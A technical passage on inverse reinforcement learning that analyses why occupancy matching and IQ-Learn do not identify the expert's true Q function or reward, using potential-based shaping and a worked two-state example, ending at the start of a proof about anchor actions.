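Kang and colleagues apply the identity to the expert's occupancies, with the learner's own reward-only value Q_π in the place of f. They also give the expert and the learner the same first state and action. With the signs arranged as above, their lemma is

E_{d_π}[r] − E_{d*}[r] = E_{d*}[ Q_π − T_{π*} Q_π ], given (s₀,a₀).

The displayed proof omits a factor 1 − β in its first line, and the definition of the operator omits a β, but neither omission affects the result. If the occupancies match, the left side is zero, so the average on the right is also zero. Kang and colleagues infer that occupancy matching minimises an "average Bellman error" but need not make the error zero at each pair.

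How much an average of zero tells us depends on where the trajectories start. For any candidate Q, subtract the equation Q_π = T_π Q_π from the residual Q − T_π Q. The reward cancels, leaving

Q − T_π Q = (I − βP_π)(Q − Q_π),

where P_π is the matrix of probabilities of moving from one state-action pair to the next under π. Since β < 1, the matrix I − βP_π has an inverse, I + βP_π + β²P_π² + …, and so

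Q − Q_π = (I − βP_π)^(−1) (Q − T_π Q).

Each row of the inverse belongs to one state-action pair. Multiplied by 1 − β, the row is the occupancy measure of an agent that starts from that pair and then follows π. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) states this result for each pair: the error in Q at a pair is the average residual from that pair onwards, divided by 1 − β.

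The two-state example has four unknown Bellman residuals, one for each state-action pair. A single start distribution combines the equations for the four starting pairs into one, which many sets of nonzero residuals can satisfy. If the occupancy-weighted average residual is zero from each starting pair separately, the four equations are independent, so every residual is zero and Q is correct.

The same formula holds with the entropy bonus for Q functions that reproduce π*, because the bonus cancels out of the difference. For the Q function with k added in R, the average residual is 0 starting from either pair in L and k/2 starting from either pair in R, so the error shows up only in trajectories that start in R.

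The lemma assumes perfect matching "given the same (s₀,a₀)", which could mean one fixed pair or each pair in turn. If the average is zero from every pair, Q_π must satisfy the expert's Bellman equation everywhere, which is the opposite of what Kang and colleagues conclude. If it is zero from only one pair, there are too few equations to force every residual to zero, but the residuals in the lemma are still zero for Q_π. This is because a learner with the expert's occupancies has the expert's policy in every state the expert reaches, so its reward-only value there equals the expert's.

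The lemma therefore concerns a function that satisfies the Bellman equation after a match. It is a stronger objection to methods that match expected rewards without matching occupancies, as apprenticeship learning can when it matches a few features. Two different policies may then earn the same reward from the same starting pair, and the residuals of Q_π can cancel without being zero. For occupancy matching itself, the argument works only in Kang's version, where Q is fitted separately and need not be the learner's value under the true reward.

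### Small residuals and missing data

An estimator will not usually make residuals exactly zero, so it matters how large the error in Q can be when the residuals are small. Fujimoto and colleagues show that if the largest residual in absolute value is C, the largest error in Q lies between C/(1 + β) and C/(1 − β). With β = 1/2, this range is fairly narrow, from 0.67C to 2C. With β = 0.99 and a largest residual of 1, the largest error could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 100.

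The worst cases are errors that all have the same sign, because they largely cancel between the two sides of the equation. When β = 0.99, adding 1 to every value of a correct function produces a residual of only 0.01 everywhere. Random errors of +1 and −1 are the same size but produce residuals of about 1. Fujimoto and colleagues also found the problem in standard benchmarks, using a million transitions from the policy they were evaluating. The method that minimised residuals directly had the smallest residuals, but its value estimates were less accurate than those of an iterative method with larger residuals.

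Missing data are a more basic problem. If the policy visits a pair that the dataset lacks, infinitely many wrong functions can satisfy the equation exactly at every pair in the dataset. Suppose the dataset in our example contains only one switch from L to R. For any c, an error of c in the values for L and 2c in the values for R leaves the residual for that switch at c − (1/2)(2c) = 0. The softmax expert takes every action with positive probability, so an unlimited dataset would eventually include every pair in the states it reaches, but a finite dataset from a large environment won't include them all.

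### Averaging with many different weights

The every-start condition is one way to prevent residuals from cancelling. Another is to keep the same data and change the weights. Uehara, Huang and Jiang (2019), in *Minimax Weight and Q-Function Learning for Off-Policy Evaluation*, use this idea to estimate how well a known policy would perform, given data collected under a different one. Unlike an expert's record in inverse reinforcement learning, their data include rewards. For a candidate Q and a weight function g, they compute

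L(Q,g) = E_data[ g(s,a) ( r + β E_{a'~π}[Q(s',a')] − Q(s,a) ) ],

which is a weighted average of residuals with the sign reversed. They then choose the Q whose worst average, over a whole class of weight functions, is as close to zero as possible. The procedure is a minimax problem: one side searches for the weights that best expose an error, and the other for the Q function that leaves the least to expose.

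The test is easy to pass with only one weight function. Uehara and colleagues show that if that weight converts the data's frequencies into the occupancies of the policy under evaluation, even a constant Q can pass, as long as it equals the policy's expected total reward. In our example, without the entropy bonus, that constant is 1.680. The residuals are 0.15 for staying in L, −1.17 for staying in R and 0.84 for switching from either state, and they average to zero when weighted by the expert's occupancies. The constant gives the right total from the start but doesn't show which action is better.

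If the data cover every state-action pair, only the correct Q function makes the weighted average of the Bellman residual zero for every square-integrable weight function. When there are finitely many pairs, we can show this by choosing a weight that is 1 at one pair and 0 at all the others. The average is then that pair's residual times its frequency in the data, so if the average is zero, the residual is too. Repeating this for every pair gives the full Bellman equation.

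A less obvious choice is the class of all weights whose mean square in the data is at most 1. Uehara and colleagues show that the worst squared average over this class is exactly the mean squared residual. The most revealing weight is proportional to the residual itself, which puts positive weight on positive residuals and negative weight on negative ones, so nothing can cancel. For the Q function with k added in R, the mean squared residual is

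0.34 × k²/4 + 0.30 × k²/4 + 0.02 × k² = 0.18k².

The expert's own occupancies gave an average of zero for the same function. The worst average over the larger class is 0.42|k|.

Uehara and colleagues say the squared residual is hard to estimate in large state spaces because it requires a class of weights too rich for any practical sample size. They aim only to estimate a policy's total reward, and for that the class, or mixtures of its members, needs to contain just the one weight that makes the data match that policy's occupancies. A method can therefore evaluate a policy accurately even when its Q function is wrong nearly everywhere.

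How rich the class must be also depends on which errors are possible. If a Q function already reproduces π*, any error is a single number per state, so two weights are enough in our example, such as the expert's occupancies from L and from R. A long record could supply both, since the steps after a visit to R form a trajectory that starts in R. But the analyst can't compute the average residual under either weight, because each residual contains the expert's unknown reward.

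### Which reward the equation refers to

Kang and colleagues write that, after occupancy matching, "r cannot be inferred from Q using the Bellman equation". This is true of the expert's reward. It would be false to say that the fitted Q violates the Bellman equation for every reward, because any bounded Q defines a reward that it satisfies:

r_Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) − β E[V_Q(s')].

The Bellman residual for the true reward r is r_Q − r. A Q function with non-zero residuals is therefore the correct value function for a different reward, r_Q.

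Take k = ln 4 in the example. The Q values in R become ln 240 and ln 16, and V_Q(R) becomes ln 256. The rewards that go with this function are

- ln 2 for staying in L, as before
- −ln 2 for switching out of L, where the true reward is 0
- ln 15 for staying in R, where the true reward is ln 7.5
- ln 4 for switching out of R, where the true reward is 0.

An expert with these rewards would stay in L with probability 1/2 and in R with probability 240/256, or 15/16, just as the real expert does. Its expected total reward from L, excluding the entropy bonus, would be 2 × (0.34 ln 2 − 0.34 ln 2 + 0.30 ln 15 + 0.02 ln 4) = 1.680, the same as the real expert's. The totals are equal because the average residual is zero. Even an analyst who knew the expert's total reward from L could not rule these rewards out.

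Distinguishing the two rewards also resolves an apparent disagreement about IQ-Learn. Kang and colleagues list it among the methods that do not fit their estimates to the Bellman equation, whereas Kang's note describes its Q function as satisfying the soft Bellman equation by construction. These statements are compatible if the list concerns the expert's reward, because the note concerns r_Q, the reward computed from Q. Computing r_Q from a fitted Q function and then recovering that Q function by solving the soft Bellman equation with r_Q as the reward checks only the arithmetic.

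## How many Q functions fit the same expert behaviour?

In the two-state example, we could add any number k to both Q values in R without changing the expert's behaviour. In any environment, we can add the same number to all of a state's Q values, choosing that number separately for each state. No other change to Q preserves the softmax policy, so infinitely many Q functions fit the expert's behaviour, and they differ only by a constant in each state.

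### What the choice probabilities determine

The softmax rule gives ln π*(a|s) = Q*(s,a) − V*(s). If we subtract the same equation for another action b, V*(s) drops out:

Q*(s,a) − Q*(s,b) = ln [ π*(a|s) / π*(b|s) ].

The choice probabilities therefore determine every difference between Q values within a state, such as the ln 15 found earlier for R. Economists usually trace this inversion to Hotz and Miller (1993), who used it in *Conditional Choice Probabilities and the Estimation of Dynamic Models* to estimate dynamic choice models with less computation. A follow-up by Hotz, Miller and colleagues (1994), *A simulation estimator for dynamic models of discrete choice*, describes the inversion as a one-to-one mapping between action values and choice probabilities. For the softmax, the mapping is one-to-one only when action values are measured relative to a reference, such as the value of one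 particular action.

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) explains why by counting. With n states and m actions there are nm Q values. The probabilities in each state must sum to 1, so the policy supplies only n(m − 1) independent numbers, which leaves n undetermined. The example has four Q values and two independent probabilities, which leaves two unknowns, the overall levels of Q in L and in R.

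Even the differences between Q values are reliable only if the expert chooses freely. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) gives an example with one state and two actions, whose rewards are 0 and 2. An unconstrained expert would take the second action with probability 0.88, but a safety rule caps it at 0.75. The log ratio of the two action probabilities is then ln 3, or 1.10, although the true difference is 2. Any true difference of 1.10 or more would lead to the same behaviour under this cap.

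### The shaping theorem and its converse

Let Φ be any bounded function of the state, and let Q̃(s,a) = Q*(s,a) + Φ(s). In the softmax, the factor exp Φ(s) multiplies both the numerator and the denominator, so Q̃ gives the same policy as Q*. It is also the true Q function of an expert with the reward

r̃(s,a) = r(s,a) + Φ(s) − β E[Φ(s')].

To check this, note that the log-sum-exp of Q̃ in the next state is V*(s') + Φ(s'). The right side of the soft Bellman equation for r̃ is therefore

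r(s,a) + Φ(s) − β E[Φ(s')] + β E[V*(s') + Φ(s')] = Q*(s,a) + Φ(s),

which is Q̃(s,a). Since the equation has only one bounded solution, an expert with reward r̃ has the Q function Q̃ and follows π*.

This change to the reward is called potential-based shaping. Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 that it also preserves the optimal policies in ordinary reinforcement learning. The added rewards telescope along any trajectory and leave only Φ(s₀), so every policy gains the same amount from a given starting state and the ranking of policies does not change. This also explains why the value differences that van der Laan and colleagues estimate are identifiable.

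The converse is just as short. Suppose that two rewards r₁ and r₂ lead to the same policy. Then Q₁ − V₁ and Q₂ − V₂ both equal ln π*, so Q₁ − Q₂ = V₁ − V₂, which depends only on the state. Call this difference Φ. Subtracting the rearranged soft Bellman equations, r₁ = Q₁ − β E[V₁] and r₂ = Q₂ − β E[V₂], gives

r₁(s,a) − r₂(s,a) = Φ(s) − β E[Φ(s')].

Two rewards produce the same policy if and only if they differ by shaping. Kang credits this result to Magnac and Thesmar's *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* (2002), and Cao and colleagues proved it for the entropy-regularised model. In their version, the policy alone does not constrain V*, so the analyst may pick any function v of the state as the value function. Exactly one reward then fits the policy, ln π*(a|s) + v(s) − β E[v(s')], and its Q function is ln π*(a|s) + v(s).

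*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the theorem to continuous states and actions. In that setting, the reward can also change on any set of state-action pairs that the expert visits with probability zero.

### A second expert in the two-state example

Take Φ(L) = 0 and Φ(R) = −ln 4. The formula for r̃ then gives a second expert, which behaves exactly like the first.

| State | Action | True reward | Second reward | Q* | Second Q | Probability, both | Occupancy, both |
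|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | stay | ln 2 | ln 2 | ln 8 | ln 8 | 1/2 | 0.34 |
| L | switch | 0 | ln 2 | ln 8 | ln 8 | 1/2 | 0.34 |
| R | stay | ln 7.5 | ln 3.75 | ln 60 | ln 15 | 15/16 | 0.30 |
| R | switch | 0 | −ln 4 | ln 4 | 0 | 1/16 | 0.02 |

The two experts have different preferences. The first values R more than L, by ln 64 − ln 16 = ln 4, and will give up an immediate reward in L to reach R. The second values both states at ln 16. It is indifferent in L because both actions give the same reward, and it rarely leaves R because leaving is penalised.

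The second expert doesn't need to look ahead, because its next state has the same value whatever it does. Each of its rewards is ln π*(a|s) plus ln 4. Cao and colleagues note that many inverse reinforcement learning methods tacitly assume a myopic expert like this, which chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its immediate reward. A method that assumes this would fit the behaviour in the example perfectly and return the second expert's reward, up to a constant.

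### Why the Lagrange multipliers are not unique

Duality leads to the same family of rewards. In Ho and Ermon's account, the rewards are Lagrange multipliers that make the learner's occupancies d(s,a) equal the expert's d*(s,a). With no penalty, they enter the Lagrangian only through the sum

Σ_{s,a} r(s,a) [ d(s,a) − d*(s,a) ].

Every occupancy measure already obeys the flow equation. If we multiply the flow equation for each state by Φ(s) and add the results, we get

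Σ_{s,a} d(s,a) ( Φ(s) − β E[Φ(s')] ) = (1 − β) Σ_s ν₀(s) Φ(s).

The right side does not depend on d, so the shaping term has the same total under the learner's occupancies as under the expert's and cancels out of the Lagrangian.

In the example, some of the four matching constraints are redundant. The flow equation for R simplifies to

½ d(R, stay) + d(R, switch) = ½ d(L, switch).

If the learner matches the expert's occupancies of 0.34 for switching out of L and 0.02 for switching out of R, this equation fixes the occupancy for staying in R at 0.30. The flow equation for L then fixes the occupancy for staying in L at 0.34. We can therefore drop the two constraints on staying, which means setting their multipliers to zero. The resulting reward is 0 for staying in either state, 0.63 for switching out of L and −3.34 for switching out of R. This reward also produces π*.

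Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour describe this redundancy geometrically. The occupancy measures form a flat set, and the shaping terms are the directions perpendicular to it. Moving the reward along these directions adds the same amount to every policy's total. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) removes the ambiguity by projecting each reward onto the directions parallel to the set, so all rewards in a family have the same projection. Comparing projections is a good way to check whether two rewards are equivalent, but the expert's reward can be any member of the family.

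### More data and other methods

The probability of any record of an expert's behaviour depends only on the start distribution, the transition law and the policy. The two experts in the table share all three, so their records have the same distribution at every sample size. An estimator of Q*(R, stay) that converges to the correct value of ln 60 on the first expert's records would also converge to ln 60 on the second expert's, where the correct value is ln 15, so no estimator can be consistent for both.

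A longer record gives better estimates of the policy and the transition law, but it cannot settle the level of Q* in any state.

Behavioural cloning has the same limit. If its policy is the softmax of a function Q, cloning maximises the average of Q(s,a) − V_Q(s) over the expert's choices. Adding Φ(s) to Q changes both terms equally, so the average stays the same. In the example, Q* and the second expert's Q function both average −0.546 per choice, and no other function does better. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves the corresponding result for a method that maximises the likelihood over rewards and value functions together, subject to the soft Bellman equation. The method's objective is constant along the shaping directions, so which of these solutions an optimiser reaches is not determined by the data and can depend on its starting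 values or on a penalty on the weights.

The averaged residuals discussed earlier are therefore only part of the problem with occupancy matching. Another method would still leave one number per state undetermined, unless the analyst had further information, such as the reward of one action in each state.

### Experts without an entropy bonus

An expert that only maximises reward reveals even less. With the true rewards from the example, staying in R for ever is worth 2 ln 7.5, or 4.03. From L, switching is worth 2.01, while staying one more step and then switching is worth 1.70. So the expert switches to R at once and never leaves.

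From this, the analyst can infer only that switching in L is at least as good as staying. Even if the other three rewards were known, the reward for staying in L could be anything up to 1.007. With those three rewards known, the softmax expert's even split between the two actions would fix that reward at ln 2.

A constant reward makes every policy optimal, so it is consistent with any behaviour. Cao and colleagues also suggest giving the observed action in each state any positive reward and all other actions zero, but the observed behaviour may not be optimal if the positive rewards differ between states. For example, with a reward of 4 for switching out of L and 1 for staying in R, the expert would do better to alternate between the states than to stay in R. Using the same positive reward for every observed action avoids this problem.

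The entropy bonus is so informative because it keeps every action's probability above zero. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) accepts that deterministic experts show only which action is best, but claims that any strongly convex, differentiable regulariser would work as well as entropy. For a counterexample, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour return to the state with rewards 0 and 2, drop the safety rule, and replace the entropy bonus with a penalty of half the sum of the squared action probabilities. This penalty is strongly convex and differentiable, yet the expert takes the second action every time, as it would for any reward difference of at least 1. Once an action's probability reaches zero, the policy no longer determines the reward difference.

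### Estimating the whole set of rewards

Some researchers have stopped trying to select one reward. In 2021 Metelli and colleagues proposed estimating the feasible reward set, which contains every reward that makes the expert's policy optimal. For a softmax expert in a known environment, the shaping theorem already describes this set exactly. Most of the work on feasible sets concerns deterministic experts, for which the set consists of all rewards that satisfy

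Q_π(s, π(s)) ≥ Q_π(s,a) for every state s and action a,

where π(s) is the expert's action in s and Q_π is its reward-only value function. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) also requires the rewards to be non-negative and sum to 1. This removes the freedom to rescale them, but a constant reward still qualifies.

Metelli and colleagues' definition requires the expert's policy to be optimal in every state, including states the expert never reaches. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, argue that a fixed dataset can support this requirement only if it covers the whole environment. They require only that the expert's policy earn the highest expected total reward from the start distribution, so more reward functions qualify.

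A second difficulty is that the analyst may not know where untried actions lead. Lazzati and colleagues therefore define two sets of rewards that can be learned from the data. The inner set contains the rewards that make the expert optimal under every transition law compatible with the data, and the outer set contains those that do so under at least one. The true feasible set lies between them. With high probability, their algorithm PIRLO produces an estimate of the inner set that lies inside the true feasible set and an estimate of the outer set that contains the true feasible set. This guarantee requires a larger sample.

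Their paper covers problems with a fixed number of steps, but the same definitions work in the two-state example. The expert without an entropy bonus never stays in L, so we can't tell from its record where staying leads. With the other three rewards at their true values, the reward for staying can be at most 1.007 if staying leads back to L, and at most 0 if it leads to R. The outer set therefore includes all rewards up to 1.007, while the inner set includes only those up to 0. The true reward, ln 2, is in the outer set only, so an analyst who picked a reward from the inner set would be certain to explain the expert's behaviour but also certain to miss the true reward.

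## Does IQ-Learn recover the true Q function by estimating Q directly?

IQ-Learn does not recover Q*, even though its objective has a single best Q function. The expert's behaviour determines Q* up to one number per state, and IQ-Learn sets those numbers using a penalty that keeps rewards small. The data give no evidence that the expert's own rewards are small in that sense.

Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021) developed *IQ-Learn*, short for inverse soft-Q learning, to avoid the adversarial training used in GAIL and ValueDICE. The method fits one Q function and derives both the policy and the reward from it. They report that adding it to a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm takes about 15 lines of code.

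### Replacing the reward with Q

The starting point is Ho and Ermon's inverse step. With normalised occupancies and the sign reversed, it chooses the reward that maximises

E_{d*}[r(s,a)] − (1 − β) E[V_r(s₀)] − ψ(r),

where V_r(s₀) is the most a learner could earn from the starting state under r, entropy bonus included. The difficulty is V_r, because computing it means solving a reinforcement-learning problem for every candidate reward.

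But every bounded Q function defines a reward, r_Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) − β E[V_Q(s')], where V_Q is the log-sum-exp of Q, and each reward comes from exactly one such Q function. The analyst can therefore search over Q instead of r. For the reward r_Q, the best policy is the softmax of Q and the best value is V_Q, so there is no reinforcement-learning problem left to solve. The objective becomes

J(Q) = E_{d*}[r_Q(s,a)] − (1 − β) E[V_Q(s₀)] − ψ(r_Q).

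Garg and colleagues first hold the policy fixed and show that rewards and Q functions correspond one to one, because the matrix I − βP_π is invertible. They then show that, for a given Q, the policy that solves the inner problem is the softmax of Q. With continuous actions the log-sum-exp is hard to compute, so the algorithm trains a separate policy towards that softmax.

Garg and colleagues most often use the penalty ψ(r) = w E_{d*}[r(s,a)²], which is the average squared reward multiplied by a positive weight w. They call it the chi-squared penalty because it produces a chi-squared distance between occupancy measures.

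This penalty makes the best Q unique. The expert's average reward is linear in r. V_r(s₀) is the maximum of a set of functions linear in r, one for each policy, so it is convex. Without ψ, the objective is therefore concave in r, but it may be flat in some directions. Subtracting a strictly convex penalty removes the flat directions, which leaves one best reward and hence one best Q function.

Some of the paper's other penalties are not strictly convex. One of them, which corresponds to the total variation distance, only caps the size of the reward. With a cap of 3 in the two-state example, Q* is optimal, but so are infinitely many other Q functions with the same softmax. Garg and colleagues state strong convexity as a condition when they discuss rewards, but omit it from their uniqueness result for Q.

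The notation can also mislead. IQ-Learn writes Q* for the maximiser of J and correctly describes it as the optimal soft Q function for the reward r*. But r* is the solution of the penalised problem, and the theorem does not show that it equals the reward the expert was following.

### The objective without its penalty

Leave out ψ and suppose that all expectations are exact. The telescoping identity lets us rewrite the starting-state term as an average over the expert's occupancies:

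(1 − β) E[V_Q(s₀)] = E_{d*}[V_Q(s) − β V_Q(s')].

Subtracting this from the average of r_Q cancels the next-state values:

E_{d*}[Q(s,a) − β V_Q(s')] − E_{d*}[V_Q(s) − β V_Q(s')] = E_{d*}[Q(s,a) − V_Q(s)].

The right side is the average of ln π_Q(a|s), where π_Q is the softmax of Q. This is the log-likelihood of the expert's actions, which behavioural cloning also maximises. Kang, who gives this derivation in the lecture note, points out that adding any function of the state to Q therefore leaves the unpenalised objective unchanged.

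The transitions cancel out of J, so they do not help to determine Q, even though the next state appears in its formula.

When IQ-Learn is trained offline on a fixed set of expert data, it reduces to behavioural cloning plus a penalty on r_Q. Garg and colleagues found that estimating the starting-state term from starting states alone led to overfitting, so they estimate it from the expert's transitions, and the cancellation then happens on any sample, however small. When the learner can interact with the environment, the algorithm estimates the same term partly from the learner's transitions. By the telescoping identity, any policy's occupancies give the term the same value, so in expectation these transitions add no information about the expert's reward.

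The penalty is still useful for imitation, because it is the only part of the offline objective that depends on the transitions. In Garg and colleagues' experiments on CartPole, where the learner balances a pole on a moving cart, training became unstable with a discount of zero but converged with a discount of 0.99.

### What the penalty selects

Since the likelihood is the same for every shift, ψ alone determines the level of Q in each state. We can calculate the result in the example for a very small weight w. In that limit the softmax of Q approaches π*, so the reward must have the form ln π*(a|s) + v(s) − β v(s'), where s' is the next state. The numbers v(L) and v(R) are still free, and the four rewards are

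- −0.693 + v(L)/2 for staying in L
- −0.693 + v(L) − v(R)/2 for switching out of L
- −0.065 + v(R)/2 for staying in R
- −2.773 + v(R) − v(L)/2 for switching out of R.

The penalty is the sum of their squares, weighted by the occupancies 0.34, 0.34, 0.30 and 0.02. Setting its derivatives with respect to v(L) and v(R) to zero gives two linear equations, whose solution is v(L) = 1.09 and v(R) = 0.80. The true values are ln 16 ≈ 2.77 and ln 64 ≈ 4.16, so IQ-Learn has shifted Q* by −1.68 in L and −3.36 in R.

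| State | Action | True reward | IQ-Learn's reward | Q* | IQ-Learn's Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | stay | 0.69 | −0.15 | 2.08 | 0.40 |
| L | switch | 0 | 0.00 | 2.08 | 0.40 |
| R | stay | 2.01 | 0.34 | 4.09 | 0.73 |
| R | switch | 0 | −2.52 | 1.39 | −1.97 |

IQ-Learn's Q function has the correct differences between actions within each state, but its levels are wrong, and it wrongly ranks L above R. Under this Q function, the expert rarely leaves R because leaving is heavily penalised. The average squared reward is 0.17 for this solution and 1.38 for the true reward, so an analyst who minimises this penalty will reject the true reward.

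The penalty causes the shift in L. Adding the same number to every reward does not change the policy, so the penalty is smallest when the expert's average reward is zero. From L, the expert then collects only its entropy bonus, which is worth 1.09. The shift of −1.68 is therefore the loss of the expert's entire expected reward of 1.680. If the penalty were the average of (r − 1)² instead, all four rewards would be higher by 1 and all four Q values by 2, with the same likelihood.

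The selected reward also depends on where the expert starts. Suppose the expert has the same preferences but starts in R. Its occupancies change to 0.02 for each action in L, 0.90 for staying in R and 0.06 for switching out of R. The penalty now gives most weight to staying in R, and the same calculation gives rewards of −1.22, −2.00, 0.19 and −1.74 in the order of the table. R is now the better state under this reward, but a reward that reflects the expert's preferences should not change with the starting state.

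With a positive weight, the optimal reward satisfies

r(s,a) = [1 − d_π(s,a)/d*(s,a)] / (2w),

where d_π is the learner's occupancy measure. Like GAIL's log-odds, this is a function of the two occupancies. At an exact match it would be zero everywhere, and a reward of zero makes the learner randomise evenly. Unless the expert does so too, the learner never quite matches it, as Garg and colleagues acknowledge. At w = 1/4, the learner in the example stays in R with probability 0.87, whereas the expert does so with probability 0.94, and the four rewards are −0.11, 0.00, 0.25 and −1.84. As w shrinks, the mismatch shrinks in proportion, and dividing it by 2w leaves the finite rewards in the table.

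At w = 0, nothing selects a shift. Making a positive w smaller weakens the gradient but doesn't change which shifts are preferred, so it doesn't reduce the interference with the true Q function. A real training run with a small w could therefore stop near whatever levels the Q function started with.

### Two readings of the Bellman equation

Distinguishing r_Q from the expert's reward settles the earlier disagreement over IQ-Learn. Kang and colleagues say the reward cannot validly be computed from such a Q function, whereas Kang's lecture note calls it Bellman-consistent by construction but not identified.

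The algebra supports the lecture note, since the soft Bellman equation holds for r_Q both before and after training. Kang and colleagues describe the method as working "given the assumption that the Bellman equation holds", but this doesn't need to be assumed.

Their verdict is right if "the reward" means the expert's true reward. Measured against that reward, the Bellman residuals of IQ-Learn's Q function in the table are −0.84, 0.00, −1.68 and −2.52. Their average, weighted by the expert's occupancies, is −0.84, so even the average Bellman error is not zero.

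Enforcing the Bellman equation more strictly can help only at state-action pairs where the analyst knows the reward from some other source. Elsewhere, the reward in the equation is unknown, and r_Q already satisfies the equation perfectly, so there is no violation to correct.

### The evidence for reward recovery

Garg and colleagues present IQ-Learn as suitable for both inverse reinforcement learning and imitation. The evidence for imitation is strong. With one demonstration on a simulated humanoid, IQ-Learn scored 5,227, close to the expert's 5,313, while ValueDICE scored 645 and GAIL 233.

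For the rewards, they report the Pearson correlation between the learned reward and the environment's own reward in five tasks.

| Task | Correlation |
|---|---|
| CartPole | 0.99 |
| Hopper (a one-legged robot) | 0.99 |
| LunarLander | 0.92 |
| Half-Cheetah (a two-legged running robot) | 0.86 |
| Pong | 0.67 |

The same comparison on Hopper gave 0.90 for GAIL and 0.72 for SQIL. SQIL (soft Q imitation learning) runs ordinary reinforcement learning with a fixed reward of 1 for the expert's transitions and 0 for the learner's.

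Adding a constant to the rewards or multiplying them by a positive number doesn't change a Pearson correlation, so the correlation cannot show that their level or scale is right. Garg and colleagues also chose the entropy weight, which sets the scale of the rewards, based on what worked well in training.

A bigger limitation is that the Hopper comparison uses total rewards for whole episodes, and state-wise shifts largely disappear from these totals. Here are the discounted totals for three trajectories in the two-state example, all starting in L.

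| Trajectory from L | True total | Total under IQ-Learn's reward |
|---|---|---|
| stay for ever | 1.39 | −0.29 |
| switch once, then stay in R | 2.01 | 0.33 |
| switch at every step | 0 | −1.68 |

Each total is too low by exactly 1.68, because the shaping terms telescope and leave only the shift in the starting state, so the totals have a correlation of 1. The correlation between the same two rewards at single steps, weighted by the expert's occupancies, is only 0.50. Any other reward with the same optimal policy would also give a correlation of 1 on discounted totals from L, including one that reverses the expert's preference between the states. If the analyst adds up rewards without discounting them, or cuts the episodes short, part of the shaping term remains and the correlation can fall below 1.

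GAIL's correlation of 0.90 may largely reflect episode length. As GAIL approaches a match, its reward approaches the same positive constant for every state-action pair, so the total reward for an episode increasingly depends only on its length. A Hopper robot that stays upright longer also tends to collect more true reward. The effect is clearer in the standard CartPole task, where the true reward is 1 at every step until the pole falls. The correlation of 0.99 there means that the learned totals track episode length. A correlation across single steps would be undefined because the true reward doesn't vary.

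The correlations show that, at least on the simpler tasks, IQ-Learn's reward ranks episodes in nearly the same order as the true reward in the environment where it was learned. That is enough to tell good episodes from bad ones there, and a method could easily have failed this test. But the correlations are not evidence about the separate rewards that make up each episode's total.

Garg and colleagues also compared IQ-Learn with classical maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning on a small grid, and the two methods found very similar rewards. The paper presents this agreement as confirmation that the rewards are correct, but it confirms them only if one of the methods is known to find the true rewards. Under the maximum-entropy model, the reward can shift in the same way unless the analyst restricts it.

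The paper's discussion is more careful than its experiments section and lists as a limitation that the recovered rewards depend on the environment's dynamics, which prevents "trivial use on reward transfer settings". In the example, this dependence comes from the term v(s) − β E[v(s')] in each reward, because the expectation is taken under the original transition law.

### LS-IQ and the mixture penalty

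In theory, IQ-Learn averages the squared reward over the expert's occupancies. This was unstable with continuous actions, so in practice Garg and colleagues averaged it over both the expert's and the learner's occupancies. In *LS-IQ*, Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2023) worked out the effect of this change and used the result to build a new algorithm, least squares inverse Q-learning.

With equal weight on the expert and the learner, the penalised objective measures a chi-squared divergence between the expert's distribution and an even mixture of the two. The optimal reward for a given learner becomes

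r(s,a) = (1/c) [d*(s,a) − d_π(s,a)] / [d*(s,a) + d_π(s,a)],

where c is the weight of the whole penalty. This reward always lies between −1/c and 1/c. Under the original penalty there is no lower bound. Take a learner in the example that chooses every action with probability 1/2, so that its occupancy for switching out of R is 0.125, against the expert's 0.02. With w = 1/4, the original penalty gives this pair a reward of −10.5. The mixture penalty with c = 1/2, which puts the same weight of 1/4 on the expert's part, gives −1.45.

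The mixture penalty depends on the learner's policy, so the best policy for a given Q is no longer just the softmax of Q. Earlier work had overlooked this. Al-Hafez and colleagues learn an additional function to correct the policy update. They also handle absorbing states, which the agent can never leave. Earlier methods implicitly gave these states a reward of zero.

These changes improve training but leave the choice among shifts as arbitrary as before. The optimal reward is still a function of the two occupancies. As c shrinks, the learner's occupancies approach the expert's, so averaging over the mixture becomes the same as averaging over the expert. In the example, the objective then gives the same four rewards as IQ-Learn's, from −0.15 to −2.52.

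LS-IQ does not recover Q* either, although Al-Hafez and colleagues show that its objective amounts to minimising a squared Bellman error. The rewards in that Bellman equation are two fixed numbers, one for the expert's data and one for the learner's, much as in SQIL. A Q function with no error would be the correct value function for those rewards. It would also leave out the entropy bonus, which LS-IQ estimates separately, so it is a different kind of quantity from Q*.

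Five years after IQ-Learn, Kang concluded that the penalty in its objective favors some equivalent rewards over others but does not identify the expert's reward. When transitions are random, squaring a sampled next-state value also biases the penalty, but removing this bias would not make the expert's reward identifiable. Kang contrasts the penalty with knowing the expert's actual reward for one action in each state, which would fix the level of Q.

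## What extra information determines the true Q function?

The expert's behaviour in one environment does not determine the level of Q in each state, so IQ-Learn sets it with a penalty. Recovering Q* requires more information about the expert. Knowing the reward of one action in every state is enough to determine Q* completely. If the analyst instead knows that the reward depends only on the state, or can observe behaviour under the same reward with a second discount factor or transition law, behaviour can determine Q* up to a single constant for the whole environment.

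### One known reward in each state

An anchor action is one whose reward the analyst already knows. Every state needs an anchor action, but it can differ between states. The classic example is replacing the engine in Rust's 1987 model of bus maintenance, which takes the cost of a new engine as given.

Magnac and Thesmar proved the underlying result for a two-period model, and Kang gives a three-step proof for an infinite horizon. Let a_s be the anchor in state s, and suppose its reward is 0.

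First, the log-ratio inversion from earlier gives Q*(s,a) − Q*(s,a_s) for every action. This leaves only the anchor action's value, Q*(s,a_s), unknown in each state.

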